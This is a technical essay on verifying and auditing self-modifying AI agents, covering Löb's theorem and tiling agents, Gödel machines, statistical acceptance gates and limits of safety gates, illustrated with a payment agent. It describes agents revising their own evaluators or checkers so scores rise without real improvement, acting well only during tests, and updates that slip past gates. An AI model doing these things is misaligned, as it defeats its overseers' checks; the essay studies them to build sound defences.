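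An agent that wants invoices paid correctly and always chooses the best option behaves exactly like one that wants them paid wrongly and always chooses the worst. More observation can't distinguish the two, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the opposite pair of goal and planner is about as simple as the true one, and that pairs in which the planner ignores the goal are among the simplest of all. They conclude that inferring a goal requires assumptions that observation can't supply.

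They were writing about people, whose planner nobody can read. An auditor can read a software agent's planner if the agent's changes come from ordinary code that scores each candidate and keeps the best. Suppose one change replaces the scoring function "share of invoices paid correctly" with "share of payments the clerk did not query". The auditor can score the new version with the old function. If the new version does better only under the new function, the agent did not judge that change by the standard in place before it. If the record includes a forecast for each change, the auditor can also check whether the agent anticipates the effects of its changes.

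When a language model chooses the changes, there is usually no separate utility function to read, so the auditor has to infer goals from behaviour. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 self-modification runs with six models. Whether and when a model stopped changing itself depended mainly on the model and much less on its assigned objective. A record of when an agent stopped changing itself is therefore a poor guide to its objective. No model in these runs developed values oriented toward deception or harm, which is mildly reassuring. But as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, a finite set of behavioural tests can't distinguish an agent with good values from one that merely acts the same way during the tests.

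Near-optimality is even harder to establish from a record because it depends on the agent's future behavior. For example, an agent that plans to stop paying on day 45 still has a perfect record on day 44.

The capacity condition is easier to check, but the 300 recorded versions aren't enough by themselves. They may all have been small even if nothing prevented the agent from adopting a much larger one. The auditor has to read the gate's rule to find out which versions it would have accepted, and then confirm that the gate applied the same rule to every change. Wang and colleagues point out that this works only if the agent can't rewrite the gate, or if every permitted edit to the gate preserves the same limit.

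## Changes to the agent's own reasoning and to its checker

Suppose d_6 replaces the payment agent's proof checker with a faster one. The limiter stays the same, so v_6 still obeys the spending rule. But the new checker will check the proofs for d_7 and every later change, and a bug in it could let through a change that breaks the rule. A similar problem arises when a change alters the axioms the agent reasons from or the test that scores its candidates.

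The simplest remedy is to put all of these in the protected layer, but then the agent can never improve them. The Gödel machine instead lets the agent rewrite nearly everything, including the part that approves rewrites.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts with software that contains two programs. One is a problem solver that acts in the world, such as an ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher that looks for proofs about the machine itself. It works from axioms that describe:

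- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the rewards and costs of instructions and events
- whatever the designers know about the environment
- the standard rules of arithmetic and probability
- the initial contents of memory, including both programs
- the utility function, for example the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life

It isn't circular for the software to contain a description of itself, since a program can print its own text.

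The searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) for at most 2^i × P(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 gets at most one step in phase 3 and at most 128 in phase 10. A technique can't write an invalid step, because it can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or reporting what some part of memory contained at a given time.

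A technique also writes a candidate rewrite. The machine runs this rewrite once it has proved, for some time t that it can still meet,

utility if it switches at t > utility if it does not switch at t.

Not switching includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the utility of any better rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that making it has higher utility than waiting for another. The inequality uses the current utility function even if the rewrite would change it, so the Gödel machine is what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent.

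The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. The axiom "The bank never executes a payment twice" could be false without contradicting any other axiom, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. He suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the searcher. That seems right if the benefit is more computing time for the problem solver. If the benefit is finding later rewrites sooner, the machine must also prove that those rewrites will be good. It can show that each will come with a proof from its own axioms, but to conclude that the rewrites will be good, it also needs the principle that whatever these axioms prove is true.

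### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Write □A for the arithmetical sentence "T proves A". We would like T to prove □A → A for every sentence A. T can't express this as a single sentence about truth, because no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, a result due to Alfred Tarski. Even taking the sentences one at a time doesn't work, because of a theorem by Martin Löb, which *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states alongside Tarski's:

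If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

So T can prove □A → A (if T proves A, then A is true) only if it already proves A. If A is "0 = 1", then □A → A is equivalent to "T is consistent". So if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1, and therefore every other statement.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists what the proof requires:

- **Necessitation:** if T proves A, then T proves □A.
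- **Distribution:** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **Introspection:** T proves □A → □□A.
- **Self-reference:** for each A there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → A). Roughly, L is "if T proves this sentence, then A".

Suppose T proves □A → A. The argument then runs as follows:

1. T proves L → (□L → A), so by necessitation and distribution it proves □L → (□□L → □A).
2. Introspection gives □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □A.
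3. Together with □A → A, this gives □L → A.
4. By self-reference, □L → A is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By necessitation, T proves □L, and with □L → A it proves A.

### Why an agent can't approve a copy of itself

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this theorem to self-modifying agents. They studied agents that approve building similar agents, which in turn approve building similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky announced a draft of their paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

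Suppose v_0 of a payment agent makes a payment p only after proving Safe(p) in T. It installs a successor only after proving in T that the successor will make only safe payments. The candidate v_1 uses the same rules but finds proofs faster. By reading v_1's code, v_0 can prove that

if v_1 makes payment p, then □Safe(p).

But to approve v_1, it has to prove that

if v_1 makes payment p, then Safe(p).

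The missing step is □Safe(p) → Safe(p). By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for payments it already proves safe. So v_0 would have to work out in advance which payments v_1 will make and prove each one safe, and v_1's faster reasoning would not help.

If the designers added the missing step to T as an axiom for every sentence, with □ referring to the enlarged system, that system would prove every sentence by Löb's theorem. It would even prove that sending the whole balance to a stranger is safe.

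Any sound gate rejects some good changes, but this obstacle is worse because it also stops the agent from approving an exact copy of itself. Moser and colleagues rule out a gate that judges every proposal correctly, whereas this obstacle arises even when the gate only has to approve one harmless proposal.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that the same obstacle affects an agent that never modifies itself. Suppose the agent may act once it has established A, and it builds an assistant that looks for proofs in T. If the assistant reports that it has proved A, the agent can't infer A from the report, so it has to obtain the proof and check every line.

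The designers could let the agent treat □A as permission for anything that A permits. This solves the assistant problem, but Weaver gives two cases where it isn't enough. In one, the agent proves "A or □A", which should be sufficient, but the agent may not be able to prove either A or □A on its own. In the other, the agent needs "A(n) for every n" but can prove only that T proves each A(n) separately.

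For an example of the second case, let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If n isn't the code of such a proof, T can prove A(n) by a mechanical check. If it is, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that A(n) is provable in T for every n. But "A(n) for every n" means that T is consistent, which T can't prove unless it is inconsistent.

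### Ways around the obstacle

An agent can trust a formal system weaker than its own. Let T_0 be ordinary arithmetic, and let T_(k+1) be T_k plus the axioms "if T_k proves A, then A" for every sentence A. An agent that uses T_300 can approve a successor that uses T_299, which can approve one that uses T_298, and so on. After 300 such changes, the agent uses T_0 and can't approve another successor that acts on proofs in any of these systems.

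This limit may not matter much in practice. Designers could start at T_1,000,000, and anyone who accepts ordinary arithmetic has good reason to accept every level above it. The greater drawback is that each version has a weaker logic than the last, so it may be unable to prove things its predecessor could, and the agent can never adopt a stronger logic.

Herreshoff found a sequence of systems that doesn't lose strength, but it allows endless procrastination. Suppose the agent has to pay Marlow Ltd eventually. It can prove that its successor will ensure that Marlow is paid, the successor can prove the same about the next version, and no version ever pays.

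Parametric polymorphism uses the same system for every version, with a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. In one form, the system has these axioms:

If κ > 0 and the system proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

Suppose each version acts only after proving "there will be no unsafe payment in the next κ steps", and otherwise does nothing. Before installing v_1, v_0 must therefore prove this statement. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, v_1 will act only after proving that the κ steps from then on are safe, and the axiom guarantees κ − 1 of them. The installation pays nothing, so it adds one more safe step, for a total of κ. So v_0 can approve v_1, and v_1 can approve v_2 in the same way. From outside, we can let κ be any number, so no step is ever unsafe.

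The drawback is a loss of proving power between versions. The axioms are consistent with κ = 0, so the agent can never prove that κ > 0. If a successor proves a statement that doesn't mention κ, such as a theorem of arithmetic, v_0 can conclude only that the statement is true if κ > 0.

In a discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* (2014), one participant suggested that the chain of successors must end when some version discovers that κ is too small. Another replied that no version ever learns anything about κ, so the agent can always approve a successor. An attempt to use infinite ordinals instead of whole numbers was wrong, as its author acknowledged.

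Weaver solves this by letting the agent act on "A is assertible" instead of A. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect justification for it. His axioms include "if A, then A is assertible" and "if every A(n) is assertible, then it is assertible that A(n) holds for every n". With these and a few others, the system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. The agent can now act on the assistant's report, on "A or □A", and on separate proofs of each A(n).

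But the agent can't in general infer A from "A is assertible". Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the first axiom and not assertible by its own meaning, so L is false. Adding the rule "if L is assertible, then L" would then imply that L is not assertible. But this is L itself, which we have just shown to be false. For a similar reason, Weaver has to give up the rule that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

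So the agent can prove that "payment p is safe" is assertible without being able to prove that p is safe. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. An outsider who accepts that the arithmetic is sound can therefore conclude that a sentence of arithmetic is true once the system proves it assertible. This covers claims about programs, which arithmetic can express. Claims about the bank would need further axioms, which could be false.

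Ahrenbach considers the logics that philosophers use for knowledge and belief. In S5, the standard logic of knowledge, □A means "the agent knows A". S5 satisfies all the conditions for Löb's theorem once the agent can think about self-referential sentences, and it has the axiom "if the agent knows A, then A". Together these imply that the agent knows every sentence, including false ones. KD45, the usual logic of belief, implies that the agent believes a contradiction.

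Ahrenbach proposes two relaxed logics that avoid this. He thinks that any humanlike agent has to be capable of self-reference, and all logics of the usual kind include necessitation and distribution, so introspection is the natural condition to drop. An agent could then know that a payment is safe without knowing that it knows. This may be a reasonable description of an agent's knowledge, but it doesn't help a proof checker, because when □A means "T proves A", introspection is a theorem and can't be dropped.

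### Later work on tiling

Most later work replaces proof with probability because, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out, Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The forum index *Tiling Agents* lists two attempts from 2018, one titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". In November 2024, Demski was still looking for people to work on the problem (*Seeking Collaborators*).

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results for agents that maximise expected utility. The agents use updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. The results assume that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so both have the same value. An agent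 that chooses its whole policy at once therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Such an agent makes all its decisions in advance, so no version has to trust another. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying and want results that also cover successors whose decisions nobody can predict. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, their first result requires its separate choices to be well coordinated, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". An agent with no strict preference for modifying itself might also do so when the options are tied.

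*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint, requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This avoids the obstacle, but somebody has to renew the guarantee when the period ends, and small errors could add up over many changes.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) proposes defining AI systems using only finite sets, and estimating the probability of failure instead of trying to prove that a system is ethical. Restricting systems to finite sets may not be enough to avoid the limits set by Löb's theorem, because a version of the theorem also applies to reasoners with limited memory and time.

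### Looking ahead and looking back

All these proposals are for an agent that must approve a successor before the successor acts. An auditor who examines a finite record afterwards has an easier task.

Suppose the record contains 300 changes, each with a proof in T that it preserves the invariant I. Together with the proof that v_0 has I, these form a proof in T that v_300 has I. The argument uses only 301 statements, each with its own proof, so the auditor doesn't need a general principle that whatever T proves is true. This is consistent with Löb's theorem, since T proves □A → A whenever it proves A.

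v_0 couldn't have reasoned this way, because the proofs did not exist yet. It would have needed a claim about every change that some later version might prove safe.

The auditor still has to believe T's axioms and can't prove in T that they are consistent. But the auditor already needed this belief to accept the proof about v_0, and needs no further belief to accept 300 more proofs in T.

If the agent changes its axioms, the auditor has to judge only those the proofs use. Suppose d_100 adds the axiom that the bank never executes a payment twice, and only the certificate for d_140 relies on it. If the axiom is false, that certificate doesn't establish its claim, and the argument for v_300 has a gap at d_140. If no certificate relied on the axiom, the auditor could ignore it when checking the record, though it could still affect what v_300 does next if v_300 acts on its own proofs.

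This argument requires the record to contain the proofs themselves. If the record shows only that the checker accepted a proof of A, the auditor is in the same position as the agent with the assistant and needs the further principle that whatever T proves is true. A Gödel machine wouldn't keep such a record by default, because it clears its proof store whenever it tries a new technique and can delete lines to save memory. Its proofs may also rely on observations, such as what a memory cell contained at a certain time. The auditor can't repeat those observations, so the record of them has to be accurate.

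The certificates must also be about behaviour. Suppose instead that each one proves "this version makes a payment only after proving in T that the payment is safe". The auditor can confirm this for v_300, but to conclude that its future payments will be safe, the auditor again needs the principle that whatever T proves is true. Adding this principle moves the auditor from T to the next system up, and one step is enough however many changes the record contains. Most people who accept T's axioms would probably accept the principle too, but it is an extra assumption. The limiter doesn't need it, because it compares numbers and doesn't act on proofs.

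### Replacing the proof checker

An operator who has to decide whether to allow d_6, the faster checker, can separate two claims:

1. The new checker accepts only genuine proofs in T.
2. Whatever T proves is true.

The first claim is an ordinary statement about a program, which T may well be able to prove. T can't prove the second, but the operator already relied on it when choosing T for the gate. So a new checker for the same logic needs a proof of correctness but no new assumption about T. Adding an axiom, however, requires someone to judge whether it is true. The obstacle is most serious when the agent has to establish both claims without outside help.

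To check the record so far, the auditor can ignore the new checker and run the original one on every certificate. Suppose a bug made the new checker accept an invalid proof for d_9. The original checker rejects it, so the auditor knows the chain of proofs breaks there and has to restart from a full review of v_9 or a later version.

### Revising the evaluator

Many self-modifying agents rely on tests instead of proofs. Suppose the payment agent's evaluator counts an invoice as correctly read if the supplier, amount and account number are all right. The agent proposes a new evaluator that ignores the account number because it is usually on file. The invoice reader's score rises from 96% to 98%, although the reader hasn't changed. Pu and colleagues warn that when an agent revises its evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the evaluator measures. The new evaluator would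 also miss a wrong account number, which is the error that matters most when a supplier changes banks.

Forty successful changes under the old evaluator would not justify adopting the new one. They are evidence that the agent reads invoices well, but not that it can design a good test. Suppose the old evaluator accepts d_41, which installs the new evaluator, because v_41 reads invoices as well as v_40 did. Reading those invoices never required the new evaluator to judge a candidate, so the result is no evidence that it can do so well.

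One safe kind of revision makes the evaluator stricter, so that it accepts only candidates the old one would also have accepted. Any guarantee that the old evaluator's acceptance provided therefore still applies. But a stricter evaluator still rejects the good candidates that the old one rejected, and accepting those is often the reason for revising it.

A more general test is to give both evaluators the same frozen candidates and compare their verdicts with a protected reference. For the payment agent, the reference could be a set of invoices that two clerks have read by hand and that the agent can't access. Suppose the owner has 40 stored candidates, and the reference shows that 30 are good and 10 are bad. The evaluators might perform like this:

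| Evaluator | Good candidates accepted | Bad candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
| New | 27 of 30 | 5 of 10 |

Because the candidates are frozen, any difference must come from the evaluators. Without the reference, the owner would see only that acceptances rose from 22 to 32, not how many of the extra ones were mistakes. The new evaluator accepts more of the good candidates but also more of the bad ones. With only ten bad candidates, the increase from two to five could be chance, so the owner should keep the old evaluator until there is more evidence.

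Frozen candidates can't show how the agent will behave once the new evaluator guides the search, because they came from a search guided by the old one. Future candidates will be those that score well on the new evaluator, perhaps by exploiting its gaps. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations with matched budgets for assessing a revised improvement mechanism. The owner could run two copies of v_40 for 50 changes each, one under each evaluator, and then compare the final readers on the protected reference.

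The reference will sometimes need to change, for example when suppliers adopt a new invoice format. If the agent could change it, the reference would be another evaluator under the agent's control, so a person has to make the change and then rerun v_0 for comparison.

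## Accepting changes on statistical evidence

The owner of the payment agent can't prove that a retrained invoice reader is better than the old one, but can test it. A test at the usual 5% level accepts a candidate that is no better than the old reader at most 5% of the time. If the agent proposes 20 such candidates and the tests err independently, the chance that at least one is accepted can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This chance can approach 100% as the agent proposes more of them.

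*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate (SGM) that limits the chance of such an error over the whole run. SGM replaces the original Gödel machine's proof of benefit with a passed test. The current version of the preprint, first posted in October 2025, makes more modest claims about some older experiments.

### An error budget for the whole run

SGM compares a candidate with the incumbent, the version now in use. Both process the same inputs, and for each input the gate subtracts the incumbent's score from the candidate's. Let U(v) be version v's average score, between 0 and 1, over the inputs the owner cares about. Accepting a candidate whose U is no higher than the incumbent's counts as an error.

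The kth test runs as follows:

1. The agent proposes changes and may try them out on development data.
2. It picks one candidate. The gate freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the way it will sample the data.
3. The gate reserves a level a_k, which is the highest chance of error this test may have, before it sees any result.
4. The gate draws fresh data and runs the test. If the candidate passes, it becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
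5. The gate records the outcome and counts a_k as spent, even if the candidate failed or something interrupted the test.

The levels have to add up to no more than the error budget B. Whatever happened earlier, the kth test accepts a non-improving candidate with probability at most a_k. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so

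P(any non-improving acceptance) ≤ a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + … ≤ B.

The tests don't have to be independent, which matters because each candidate depends on what the earlier tests accepted. But the agent must pick each candidate before it sees the fresh data for that candidate's test.

With a budget of 0.05, the owner could use the levels

a_k = 0.05/(k(k + 1)).

The first test then gets a level of 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n levels add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which stays below 0.05 however large n is. With a probability of at least 95%, every accepted change improves U, so the current version is at least as good as all its ancestors and small losses can't accumulate as they do in bio-creep. This requires U to keep the same scoring rule and the same mix of inputs throughout.

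Here k counts tests, not accepted changes, so an auditor also needs a record of the failures. Suppose the agent tested 100 candidates at a level of 0.025 each, and the record contains only the two that passed. The levels of those two add up to 0.05, but the levels of all 100 add up to 2.5. A restart that resets the count to 1 would cause a similar undercount. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, access to the fresh data and the budget accounts in the protected layer.

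### How much data a test needs

Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is enough for a simple test based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value. Let μ be the candidate's true gain and β the chance of missing it. The test succeeds with probability at least 1 − β if the number of inputs n satisfies

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/a_k) + √ln(1/β))².

Suppose a new invoice reader is five percentage points more accurate than the old one (μ = 0.05), and the owner wants a 90% chance of detecting the improvement (β = 0.1).

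| Test | Level a_k | Invoices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | about 9,500 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | about 14,700 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | about 20,100 |

The tenth test has a level 55 times stricter than the first but needs only 56% more invoices, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the level. The size of the gain affects the number of invoices far more. To detect a gain of one point, the first test would need 25 times as many, or about 236,000.

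The formula covers any scores between 0 and 1. When each reading is either right or wrong, a more efficient test uses only the invoices on which the two readers differ. Suppose that on 200 fresh invoices, only the new reader is right on 14 and only the old one is right on 4. The net gain of ten is the same as for d_3. If the readers were equally good, each of those 18 invoices would have a 50% chance of going to the new reader, and the chance of it getting 14 or more would be 1.5%. The candidate passes if this is the agent's first test (threshold 2.5%) but fails if it is the second (threshold 0.83%). The gate can't then add another 200 invoices and repeat the test, because the test's error rate assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

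A gate can use a betting test to check results as they come in. It starts with one imaginary coin and bets a fixed fraction of its money on the candidate for each invoice. It wins the amount it bet if only the candidate is right, and loses that amount if only the incumbent is right. If the candidate isn't better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/a_k coins is at most a_k. The first test can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the gate has 40 coins, and the tenth as soon as it has 2,200.

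An auditor who compares v_n directly with v_0 needs far less data than one who tests each change. If ten accepted changes each gained one point, then by the same formula, detecting the ten-point total at the 5% level takes about 2,100 fresh invoices, compared with more than 236,000 for each separate change.

### Error rates and costs in experiments

To measure error rates, Wu and colleagues needed a task where they knew every version's true score. They chose a program that estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals. A change alters the number of intervals, and the score is the share of areas that the program gets right to within 0.001. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals, with these average results:

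| Gate | Sequences with a non-improving acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only (8 comparisons) | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then SGM | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Testing clearly helped, but the error budget did not improve on tests at a fixed 5%. When the areas had to be right to within 0.0001, even the screening made no errors. All three gates that accepted anything then reached the same score, so the further tests added work without improving the result.

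In simulations with artificial gains and losses, SGM's budget lowered the share of sequences containing an error from 3.35–3.95% under the fixed level to 0.15–0.20%. But nearly all these errors were acceptances of changes that had no effect. Under the fixed level, a harmful change was accepted in at most one sequence in 2,000.

SGM also missed more improvements. When the largest gains were 0.25, it accepted 5.0 good changes per sequence instead of 5.4. When the largest gains were 0.10, it accepted 0.3 instead of 1.3. A change with a gain of 0.10 had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level but less than a 5% chance at the level of the tenth test. The tests were limited to 512 observations, and no test with that limit could have given the change more than a 15% chance of passing at the tenth test's level.

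Forty proposals may be too few to show the value of a budget. A gate with a fixed level does not limit its total risk, so its error rate should keep rising in a longer run, while SGM's stays below 5%.

Wu and colleagues also tried SGM on a real image classifier, but in only two tests. In 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, the first candidate alone was right on 3,941 and the incumbent alone on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate had gained 0.4 points on development data, but in fresh draws it alone was right on 401 and the incumbent alone on 405, so the gate kept the incumbent. On images not used in these decisions, the first change gained 12.0 points and the second would have gained 0.04. Each test took about half a minute of computing, compared with four hours for the training. Two tests are too few to show whether the error rate holds over a long run.

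The current version of the paper no longer counts several acceptances from older experiments as certified. In one, the average gain was above two points, but the reported lower confidence limits were far below zero. An auditor who finds "accepted" in a record therefore still needs the paired results and the test the gate applied to them.

### When the agent changes its own test data

A new version can change the inputs that the agent receives. If a new invoice reader handles scans well, the clerk may start sending it more of them, and its accuracy on last month's invoices is then no longer a reliable estimate of its accuracy on the invoices it now receives.

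SEA, the system behind Sengupta's certificates, adapts SGM to this situation. It widens the margin of error to allow for the shift that a change may cause, and it tests for trends over time. The language model stays frozen, and the agent can change only its harness and a small component that chooses among written strategy hints. This limit makes it possible to measure how far two versions differ. The certificates also record the gate's decision and the measurements behind it. The gate can report that it found no acceptable change.

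Sengupta proves no new guarantee, and leaves open whether the published guarantees that SEA relies on still hold when an agent generates its own data. The experiments don't settle this either. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SEA's mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another, but the SGM-style gate was left out of these runs because it took too long. They were also single runs, so some of the gain may be luck.

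### How much each change gains

SGM's guarantee gives only the direction of each change. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, a September 2026 preprint, also gives a minimum size. It separates the tasks that the current agent fails from those it already handles. Let Z be the share of tasks it fails, L the amount that a candidate adds to the overall score through those tasks, and D the average change, up or down, in its score on the others. Then

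overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

Suppose the payment agent misreads 10% of invoices and a candidate corrects half of these, so L is 0.05. If D is at most 0.02, the overall gain is at least 0.05 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.032. The gate has only estimates of Z, L and D, so it allows for a margin of error in each. With margins of 0.01, the guaranteed gain drops to 0.05 − 0.01 − 0.91 × 0.03, or about 0.013. The gate accepts a candidate only if this number is positive.

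If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most 5%, the probability is at least 95% that v_n's total gain over v_0 is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. An auditor can compute this sum from the record if the tasks and the scoring have stayed the same.

Once the agent is good enough, this rule can't accept any more changes. It counts the full change it allows on working tasks as a possible loss. Suppose it allows a change of 0.02, the evaluation errors total 0.03, and each task is scored as right or wrong. Once the agent fails fewer than about 4.9% of its tasks, even a candidate that corrected all of them would be rejected. More test data would lower this limit by reducing the evaluation errors. The preprint also offers a second rule, which uses each candidate's measured losses on working tasks and can accept improvements that the first would reject.

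An agent can also stall because it no longer proposes anything good enough. If each proposal has a 2% chance of meeting the requirements, a batch of 20 contains a suitable one only 33% of the time. The preprint constructs a case in which a successful first update produces an agent that can never propose another suitable change. A lack of suitable proposals and a gate with too little data look the same in the record, since both produce a long series of rejections. To tell them apart, the operator can run further experiments to estimate how often the agent proposes a suitable change.

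### A ceiling on safety gates

A safety gate must block unsafe changes while accepting enough safe ones. In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) calculates how many safe changes a gate can accept if it classifies each change from measured features.

Suppose the gate computes a score for each change and accepts those above a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for unsafe changes and Δ for safe ones. If the gate accepts a share δ of the unsafe changes, it accepts a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ) of the safe ones, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. No other rule that uses the same score can accept a larger share of the safe changes without accepting more than δ of the unsafe ones.

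Now let the values of δ over N steps add up to a budget B. The best plan is to divide the budget equally, which gives an upper limit on the number of safe changes accepted:

U = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

For a million steps, a budget of 1 and a separation Δ of 1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Each step may let through one in a million unsafe changes, which puts the threshold at 4.753.
2. The score of a safe change exceeds 4.753 as often as a standard normal variable exceeds 3.753, which has a probability of 0.0000872.
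3. Over a million steps, this comes to 87.2 acceptances.

The ceiling is 32.7 for 10,000 steps, so a run a hundred times longer allows less than three times as many acceptances.

The gate would accept 87 changes if every proposal were safe, and an average of one unsafe change if every proposal were unsafe. A budget of 1 doesn't usefully limit the probability of accepting an unsafe change, because the union bound only caps that probability at 1. With SGM's budget of 0.05, the ceiling drops from 87 accepted changes to about 8.

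### More evidence for each candidate

The calculation keeps Δ at 1 however long the run lasts, but a gate can often collect more evidence. Averaging m independent measurements of the same candidate reduces the noise and raises Δ to √m. With 23 measurements, Δ is about 4.8, and the gate accepts 52% of safe changes, or about 517,000 in a million steps, with the same budget of 1. For a billion steps, 36 measurements per candidate are enough to accept half of the safe changes. Gathering more evidence therefore avoids the ceiling, as long as the measurements are independent.

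Wu and colleagues prove a related limit. If the levels add up to a finite budget and there is a fixed cap on the strength of evidence any one test can give for a candidate, the expected number of acceptances is finite even in an endless run. In their simulations, where each test used at most 512 observations, this limit is 2^512 times the budget, far too large to matter. A gate that collects more evidence for later tests can avoid the limit.

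Further measurements don't help if they miss what makes a change unsafe. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the gate examines. If a gate checks only an edit's length and file name, it can't separate a safe edit from an unsafe one that matches on both, however often it repeats the measurement. In three physical control systems, the reported separation was only 0.059 to 0.091. Even if repeated measurements were independent, a gate would need about 2,700 to 6,500 of them per change to accept half of the safe changes in a million steps.

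Scrivens contrasts the figure of 87 with about 500,000 for a verifier that proves each accepted change safe. The second figure comes from assuming that the verifier accepts half of one million proposals and never makes a mistake, not from a measurement.

The proposed verifier works on versions that consist of numbers, such as a model's weights. Suppose someone has shown that a robot controlled by v_0 stays at least a distance m from every obstacle, and that moving the weights by a distance x shifts the robot's path by at most L × x. Every version within a distance m/L of v_0 is then safe too, at least in the situations the first proof covered. The verifier only has to compute the distance from v_0.

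In Scrivens's trials, such verifiers accepted 29% of changes to a small controller and 35% of changes to GPT-2, a 2019 language model. For GPT-2, "safe" meant only that its errors in predicting text stayed below a set limit. Scrivens estimated L from sample points and multiplied the result by five for caution, so the guarantee depends on that estimate.

Accepted changes also can't keep building on one another, because every version has to stay within the same distance of v_0. If half of all random changes land within this distance, a typical change is about as long as the distance. With thousands of weights, two random changes are nearly at right angles, so two in a row would end at about 1.4 times the allowed distance from v_0, and the verifier would reject the second. To continue, someone would have to prove the new version safe and measure later changes from it. For a model with seven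 billion weights, the formula in the preprint allows only about two training steps. An agent that kept improving through 500,000 changes would therefore need a great many new proofs.

The verifier is a yes-or-no rule on a measured quantity, the distance from v_0. It beats the ceiling because no unsafe version lies within the permitted distance, so safe and unsafe versions don't overlap there. A gate that used the same distance as its score would do just as well, because the result depends on the information the gate has, not on whether it is called a classifier or a verifier.

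### Updates that look identical to the test

If a test doesn't measure the harm that a change causes, no error budget can fix this. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, put it as a simple proposition. Let r(u) be everything that a gate reads about an update u. For any two updates u and v, and any decision rule g,

if r(u) = r(v), then g(r(u)) = g(r(v)).

The proof is immediate, since g receives the same input both times. A different threshold or a better-calibrated score doesn't help, because these also depend only on r.

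Duan and colleagues found such pairs by running every possible update in six small grid worlds. In one, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt, and the gate receives only the reward and the number of steps. Four updates earned a reward of 50 in five steps, so the gate has to accept all four or none, even though two of them displaced the sushi. Four of the six worlds contained harmful updates that the gate couldn't distinguish from safe ones.

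The payment agent has the same problem. The note from d_2 is "Keep the approval request short". Another version could add "but always give the account number". If the 50 regression tests check only whether the agent asks for approval, both versions pass all of them, but only the first could hide a changed bank account from the clerk.

DoppelVet adds a comparison before the agent stores an update:

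1. It searches for alternatives that give the gate exactly the same readings, and picks the one whose visible behaviour differs most from the candidate's.
2. It runs both from the same saved state, and a language model judges whether the candidate is riskier than the alternative. The model sees the pair in both orders, and DoppelVet averages the two scores, because such judges often favour whichever option comes first (or second).
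3. It accepts the candidate, rejects it or abstains, and also applies any fixed checks. If it finds no alternative that behaves differently, it abstains and the agent stays as it was.

For the two notes, the judge would see two approval requests side by side, one with the account number and one without. The missing number is easier to notice this way than when the judge sees only the request that lacks it.

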